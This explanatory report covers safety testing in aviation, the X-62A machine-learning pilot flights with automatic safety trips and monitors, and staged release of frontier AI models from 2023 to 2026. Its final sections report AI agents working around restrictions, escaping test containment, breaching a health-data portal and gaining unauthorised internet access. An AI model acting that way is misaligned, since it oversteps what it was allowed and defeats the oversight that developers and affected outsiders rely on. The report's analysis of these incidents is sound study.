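A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose normal pressure produces a stress of 40,000 pounds per square inch at the corner of a window, and the metal stretches permanently at 55,000. Twice the normal pressure would produce 80,000, but the metal stretches and carries only 55,000. When engineers release the pressure, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there falls by the full 80,000, leaving the corner in compression at −25,000. On later pressurisations the stress goes from −25,000 to +15,000 instead of from zero to +40,000. The swing is the same size, but much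 of it is now in compression, which tends to hold cracks closed.

The aircraft in service had not had this treatment, so the 18,000 cycles were a poor guide to how long they would last. Flight tests could have revealed the error only if a prototype had made as many pressurised flights as the airliners that failed. Manufacturers now normally use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

### Two battery failures in 52,000 hours

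The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries, each with eight cells. On 7 January 2013, after the 183 passengers and 11 crew had left, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* describes heavy smoke coming from one battery and two flames at its connector. That battery served the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US fleet the same day.

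During certification, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown about 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. Even at that limit, the expected number of events was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one in 26,000 hours, 385 times the limit. Two events are too few for an accurate estimate, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about one in 215,000 hours, is 47 times the limit.

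The main assumption that failed was that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. In Boeing's certification tests, such a short had produced smoke but no fire, and the neighbouring cells had survived. At Boston, one cell overheated and set off the others in turn. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013*, an online summary of the investigation, adds that Japanese investigators of the second event similarly concluded that certification had "underestimated" the effects of a cell short-circuiting.

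The flight-test programme was unlikely to expose the mistake. At an average rate of one event in 26,000 hours, a crew flying 3,000 hours would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing none.

### How much safety test hours can demonstrate

If a failure happens at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So engineers who have seen no failures in n hours can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n.

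| Hours without a failure | Roughly equivalent to | Rate that 95 per cent confidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | A flight-test programme | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 million | 400 airliners flying for a year | Below 1 in 400,000 |
| 30 million | The same fleet flying for 25 years | Below 1 in 10 million |
| 3 billion | The same fleet flying for 2,500 years | Below 1 in a billion |

The customary limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, so a 3,000-hour test programme is a million times too short to verify it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same calculation for software and puts the requirement at three billion runs without a failure.

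Even a long, successful service record is not enough to show that a failure is rare enough to meet the limit. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. If those flights averaged two hours and a particular failure had never occurred, the record would support only an upper bound of about 1 in 41 million hours on the failure's rate, which is 24 times the limit.

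The calculation also assumes that test hours resemble service hours, which was not true for the Electra and the Comet. Three billion test hours on new airframes with sound engine mounts would have revealed nothing about worn airframes or damaged mounts.

### Analysis, redundancy and component tests

Engineers make up most of the difference by breaking the problem into parts they can check. Suppose an aircraft is in danger only if two independent devices both fail, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the crew checks both before every one-hour flight, the chance that both fail on the same flight is 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can demonstrate that directly, but running 100 copies of each device on test rigs for 3,000 hours each without a failure would support the figure of 1 in 100,000.

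The result holds only if the failures are independent. If one failure in a thousand also disables the second device, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, 100 times as often as if the failures were independent. The 787's battery cells were so close together that one overheating cell could destroy the rest.

The backup also has to be working when the crew needs it. If it can fail without anyone noticing and mechanics inspect it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed averages 0.5 per cent. The combined rate then rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 20 million. The Electra may have had this problem, if a broken upper mount left the engine looking normal. Since 1978 US rules have favoured damage tolerance, which requires a cracked structure to stay strong enough until a planned inspection finds the crack.

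Analysis can reduce testing by narrowing where a failure could occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* cuts its three billion runs to three million by applying a weight of one in a thousand. Such a reduction is sound if engineers have ruled out failure in the other 999 cases. Boeing had not done this when it used a similar factor for MCAS.

Component tests let engineers create conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in flight, such as by cutting a mount, short-circuiting a cell or putting years of pressure cycles on a fuselage in a few weeks. But the test has to reproduce the way the part will fail in service. De Havilland's fuselage section had a different loading history from the airliners, and Boeing's battery tests did not produce the kind of failure that spread from cell to cell at Boston.

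### Learning from the first aircraft in service

An authority doesn't need to know at certification that a design will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes a way to build confidence in stages. Analysis and about 1,000 test flights need only justify the first six months of service with a small fleet. If nothing fails, that experience helps justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

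For example, suppose analysis makes engineers 90 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and the system then completes 1,000 flights without failing. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 flights is then at most 2.6 per cent, whatever failure rate a fault would cause. Without the analysis, the same record would still be consistent with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or about three failures in the next 1,000 flights. Most of the protection therefore comes from the earlier analysis, and if the 90 per cent is overconfident, passengers bear the extra risk.

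Staged service also depends on someone finding the cause of a failure before it happens again. After the first Electra crash, investigators had only badly damaged wreckage and no explanation, and the fleet kept flying at full speed for almost six months. The Comet's operator suspended flights but resumed them before anyone knew the cause. The 787 batteries survived well enough for investigators to see how the failure had spread, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded until Boeing had a fix.

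The FAA uses airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders to operators, to turn such findings into repairs or limits on the whole fleet. It issued directives to restrict the Electra's speed in 1960 and to ground the 787.

The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in nearly six million. This rate shows how safe the combination of safeguards has become, but not how much each one contributes, because it also reflects training, weather, air traffic control and weapons.

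Investigators never established for certain what had started the short circuits in the 787's batteries, so Boeing could not be sure of preventing another. It added insulation between the cells, changed the charger, and enclosed each battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA let the 787 return to service in April 2013. On 14 January 2014, a cell failed in the main battery of another Japan Airlines 787, parked at a gate in Tokyo, and the new enclosure contained the damage.

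## Flight-testing machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

US Air Force engineers can't fully analyse some of the software they test, so they aim to contain a failure instead of ruling it out, much as Boeing did with the 787's battery. The Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that experimental programs can fly, including some that learned to dogfight by trial and error. If the aircraft approaches any of more than 200 limits, it disconnects the program and returns control to a safety pilot.

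### How the aircraft takes back control

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat test aircraft that has flown since the 1990s. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747. In 2022 the Air Force added a system that lets outside developers connect their software. The software sends commands as if to a simulated aircraft, and VISTA converts them into movements of the real control surfaces. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that in a typical test, the pilot flies to the right altitude and speed, and the person in the front seat then loads the experiment.

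The automatic limits, called safety trips, date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force did not change them in the 2022 upgrade. According to The Air Current, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Calspan (2005), the company that helps operate the aircraft, describes the automatic monitor that backs up the safety pilot as quad-redundant.

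The limits enclose a smaller region than the F-16's full envelope. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, explain that this leaves the safety pilot room to recover if a test crosses a boundary. The pilot needs that room because the aircraft keeps its momentum after the software disengages. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that when this happens, "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

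The X-62A tests put new machine-learning pilots in control of a familiar aircraft in familiar conditions, whereas in most envelope expansion an experienced pilot takes an unfamiliar aircraft into new conditions. Gray says the team classed every test as low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

### From simulated dogfights to the first flights

The dogfighting software came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. Its developers trained programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and a scoring rule rewards the ones that work. In August 2020 the winning agent in a DARPA contest defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

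These early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could therefore win with manoeuvres that would have broken a real F-16. The developers added structural limits before live flights began.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a build-up from pure simulation to simulation with real hardware and then to flight. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, gives some of the scores it expected from an agent before a live flight. The agent had to score a kill in more than 90 per cent of its offensive matches and be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones.

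DARPA had also planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first. Its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that using VISTA let the programme skip this phase and save a year or more. Skipping it was reasonable in terms of crew safety, since the safety trips already limited what a bad agent could do. However, it meant that the programme first compared simulation with flight on a full-size fighter.

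AI agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, which DARPA shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on longer-range combat. The opponents were virtual, so the agents could make mistakes at close range without risking a collision. DARPA reported no major problems. It noted "some differences" from the simulations but did not say what they were.

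### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose encounters. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. The latter was probably their closing speed, because fighters usually fly much more slowly in a turning fight.

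According to Shield AI, two of the criteria for a "knock it off" call were descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at a combined 1,200 mph cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds and 1,000 feet in 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot who waited for a wrong turn at such distances would probably have had no time to correct it. Protection had to come from separating the flight paths earlier and from automatic collision avoidance, which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* lists among the functions of the safety trips.

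During the flights, pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says that later flights were safer and more precise. The agent's simulated kill rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because an agent can win while flying in a way that a human opponent finds dangerous.

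The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how many of the real dogfights the agents won.

### How often the safety pilots took over

Kohler writes that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crew did not have to take control during the preparatory flights either. According to DARPA's video, which The War Zone quotes, the agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow.

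These statements are about pilots' decisions and training rules, and none gives the number of automatic safety trips. An agent could cause a trip without the pilot touching the switch. Gray's description shows that he has experienced trips, but they may have happened during other experiments he has flown on the aircraft.

The number of flights is also slightly uncertain. Kohler gives 21 for the campaign, and The War Zone places them in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 came before the dogfights, which would make the total higher than 21.

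If 21 similar flights pass without a takeover, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 13 per cent of such flights would need one. That is weak evidence for a system that will fly thousands of times. The X-62A flights also differed from one another, because at least four organisations supplied agents, the tasks became harder, and the software kept changing.

### Software that changes between flights

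The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or almost 5,000 per flight on average. The War Zone reports that the team reprogrammed the software almost daily. Air & Space Forces Magazine says engineers could load new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off.

When the X-59's mechanics refitted its engine and panels, the crew planned to begin the next flight by repeating an earlier condition. Retraining an agent can have wider effects than refitting a part, because training adjusts numbers throughout a neural network. A change that makes the agent approach its target more gently may also alter how it behaves in a steep dive. Results from the old version are useful evidence about the new one, but engineers can't assume that they still hold. If engineers replace a version after one flight without a takeover, that flight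 alone is consistent with a takeover rate of up to 95 per cent.

The safety trips made this pace possible because they did not depend on the agent. The same monitor would stop any version at the same limits, so the engineers did not have to prove each new version safe. An official from the laboratory's programme said his team could retrain an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. The build-up therefore tested the monitor, the connections to the aircraft and the accuracy of the simulator over many flights, but each agent over only a few.

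Even without retraining, an agent can be hard to test in small steps. Col. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that a machine-learning program may respond to the same request in two completely different ways. Yet Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a trained control network usually gives the same output for identical inputs. Both can be true because two real dogfights never begin identically, and a small difference can lead an agent to choose another manoeuvre, much as a tiny change in aileron could greatly change a YF-102's roll.

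Some software may also change during a flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes X-62A tests of a control system meant to "learn-on-the-fly".

### A gentler limit, tested in 2024

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance if the purpose is to fly close to a limit. In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tried a less abrupt system called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds h, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during that turn, and then mixes two commands:

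command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. Far from a limit, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot has full control. At βh = 0.5, the backup manoeuvre supplies 61 per cent of the command, and when h reaches zero, it supplies the whole command.

The crew completed 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot trying to exceed the limits. In one test he tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them.

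To limit load, the program capped the command at 4 g. In the engineers' model, the aircraft's load could never overshoot the command, so the cap guaranteed that it would stay within the limit. In flight, the load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, so the guarantee held only approximately for the real aircraft. The tests also did not show how Guardrails would work with a learned agent, which might fly in ways that no human pilot would try.

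### A quarter of a second's warning

Another way to avoid an abrupt stop is to warn the pilot before the aircraft reaches a limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated test of a statistical method for doing this, using an aircraft model from members of the Test Pilot School. The simulated pilot applied rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to give a warning at least 0.25 seconds before that.

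To allow for uncertainty about how the aircraft would respond, the researchers drew its characteristics at random from a known range and ran the manoeuvre until they had 50 unsafe examples and many safe ones. The monitor uses the three latest readings to predict the aircraft's motion a quarter of a second ahead. It then scores the prediction by whether it is closer to a safe example or an unsafe one, with lower scores for greater danger.

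A method called conformal prediction sets the score at which the warning sounds. If a new unsafe run comes from the same source as the 50 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 51. If the researchers set the threshold at the 46th-lowest old score, the chance that the new score is at or below it is at least 46/51, or 90 per cent, so the monitor misses at most about 10 per cent of unsafe runs. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without sounding the warning all the time is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

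The team repeated the process with ten sets of examples and tested the monitor on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum, and there were few false alarms. The monitor did better than a warning based on the current sideways acceleration. But a simpler monitor, which used only the predicted sideways acceleration as its score and set its warning threshold by the same conformal method, did at least as well. The more elaborate method would be useful mainly where engineers can't express the danger as one number, such as when it depends on a long structural calculation.

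The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the range the engineers simulated. If its characteristics lie outside that range, the 10 per cent figure no longer applies. The Space Shuttle's pitch error on its first flight was outside even the wider of its two error bands, so falling outside the simulated range is a serious risk with a new design.

The 10 per cent is also an average over many imagined aircraft, whereas a test crew has only one. In this model, an aircraft responds the same way each time, so a monitor that misses the danger once will miss it whenever the pilot repeats the manoeuvre. A quarter of a second's warning is also short for a person, since FAA guidance commonly allows a pilot a full second just to recognise a malfunction. It would be more useful to an automatic system like the X-62A's safety trips.

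### Real sensors and other aircraft, 2026

By 2026 the X-62A's agents were doing more than dogfighting. In February The Aviationist (2026) reported tests of missile-evasion software, with pilots aboard who could disengage it. In April agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards a T-38 jet. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Real sensors add a new source of error, because an agent that flies well may still respond to a false reading. The school also tested extra rules in April to keep agents within limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

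Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust learned software enough to test it more, because they have tested it too little. The X-62A helps because crews can fly software on it before they trust that software. Demand for such flights is high. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for the 2027 and 2028 financial years, when it had planned to choose three research scenarios.

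When an agent moves to another aircraft, though, it no longer has the X-62A's safety trips. The laboratory's agents made 10 flights on the X-62A before flying the XQ-58A, a drone with no safety pilot, in July 2023. The drone needed its own layers of protection, and the earlier flights could not show how the agents would behave without the X-62A's limits. In April 2024 Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

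The next test aircraft are ordinary F-16s with an added autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one, with a pilot aboard who could switch back to human control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running the DARPA programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and whether people could trust it.

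## Staged release of frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

Each agent on the X-62A had a narrow task, and the same monitor could stop any of them at a fixed altitude or load. People use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for almost anything that involves text or software, so these models have no comparable set of limits. Developers have instead tried to increase the models' capabilities and widen access in stages, testing each model before more people can use it.

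### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would release steadily more powerful systems, learn from how people used them, and give society time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that this approach assumes gradual progress, because weaker systems would teach developers little about highly capable AI that arrived in a single jump. OpenAI now expects a series of steps, so it treats each system as a guide to making the next one safe.

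OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and had outside experts look for dangerous behaviour before releasing it in March 2023. After that, ordinary users supplied far more evidence than any test team could.

Staged release works only if the harm from each release is small enough to learn from, and if someone notices it. Models are also used inside the company before public release. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

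### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pattern, in which the developer identifies dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and explains how it will measure them and what safeguards it could add.

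The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. In self-improvement, a model reaches the high level if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One sign of the critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

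Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework adds lower alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Buhl and colleagues similarly allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must write a new case once the gains exceed that allowance.

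Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Because an expectation is enough, a forecast alone can trigger the threshold. The wording also leaves Anthropic a lot of room to judge what is plausible.

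### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

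On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company relied on these safeguards to make the model safe to sell.

The organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had about two months' head start with an ability that had arrived seven months early. Whether that was enough depends on how fast they could repair their software and how well the filters worked. Anthropic has since become more cautious about the filters, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would not make new frontier models generally available until its protections against misuse had improved.

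On 12 June, three days after the general release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July.

### What developers can forecast before training

Developers can forecast a model's error on text quite well. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Perplexity measures its uncertainty. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power C:

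loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Developers find a, b and c by training small models. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing power they used. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4.

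Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Developers measure dangerous abilities mainly after training, by having the finished model attempt tasks such as breaking into a test computer. They also have to observe how it behaves, such as whether it respects a restriction that blocks its goal. They can't predict either result from the loss curve, and later training makes prediction harder because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

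OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, report that Pachocki lists several weaknesses, including the measure's distance from tests that developers can act on. They add that companies could game perplexity, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict every word containing a Z badly, so its perplexity would understate its ability. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than none.

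### How accurate the forecasts have been

The best-known forecasts of AI ability extend a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models.

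The trend has steepened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 110 days (3.6 months) by November 2026.

Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. But extending the historical trend would have given a forecast that was far too low. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and doubling every 210 days would have raised it to about 7.5 hours by 20 November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. Both figures were off by a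 factor of three to four, though the second comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

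The trend's implications for work outside the tests are less clear. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026) likewise found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index fell short of its standard for employees.

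Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's trend implied task lengths 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those measured at Google. Some gap is unsurprising, since real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer. More damaging to the trend, Naam found that task lengths at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than it implied. If this finding is right, the 3.6-month figure overstates the growth in useful ability as well as its level.

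There is also no agreed scale for the size of a step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount. A model's score may rise by a few points while its practical ability changes a lot, or by many points with little practical change.

### How far AI moves during a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the abilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

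If horizons double every 3.6 months (about 110 days), they grow by a factor of 2^(d/110) in d days. The table shows this growth for a model whose horizon starts at 27 hours.

| Period | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 9% | 29 hours |
| 42 days (the minimum delay to its next pretraining run) | 30% | 35 hours |
| 60 days (shorter proposed wait) | 46% | 39 hours |
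| 90 days (longer proposed wait) | 77% | 48 hours |
| 153 days (Fable 5 to Fable 5.2) | 163% | 71 hours |

These figures show how far the trend moves during each period, but waiting does not divide a new model into smaller steps. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5. At METR's rate, five months brings a jump of more than two and a half times. The wait gives the company 14 days to examine that whole jump before it uses the new model in its research.

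The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of growth, which is longer than any of the proposed waits. This kind of error would largely cancel out when comparing two models on the same tasks, but not when comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

Two analyses have estimated how much the waits would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If every improved AI model had to wait 60 to 90 days, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same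 forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on safety and security. The rest of its research continues during the delay. Lifland's median estimate is that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks may still help improve security, which his estimate does not measure.

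These estimates all depend on one uncertain model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is weak evidence. But they are all well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than the threshold of a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

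METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date. At the growth rate METR gives for time horizons, they would have doubled in that time.

On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which was too wide for anyone to be confident which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. In a securities filing that week, the company said it "may imminently meet"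 the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR saw internal records and interviewed researchers, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

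*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had earlier covered the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. The later assessment had much wider access and was a clear improvement.

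### Agents that acted outside their tests

Developers also lost control of some of the tests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a summer of revelations that groups of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet. The companies responsible were often unaware.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian health-data portal in June, and Information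 Age reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026), argue that the hacking incidents showed poor security rather than models running out of control, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They have a point, since a company decides whether its test system can reach the internet. But the incidents also showed that the models would work around restrictions, and better security would not change that. Whichever explanation matters more, tests meant to show whether the models were safe exposed outsiders to them.

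### Who could stop a release

Developers made most of the decisions to hold back. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Amodei said that no such incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. METR could publish an unwelcome finding, subject to Anthropic's redactions, but could not stop a model.

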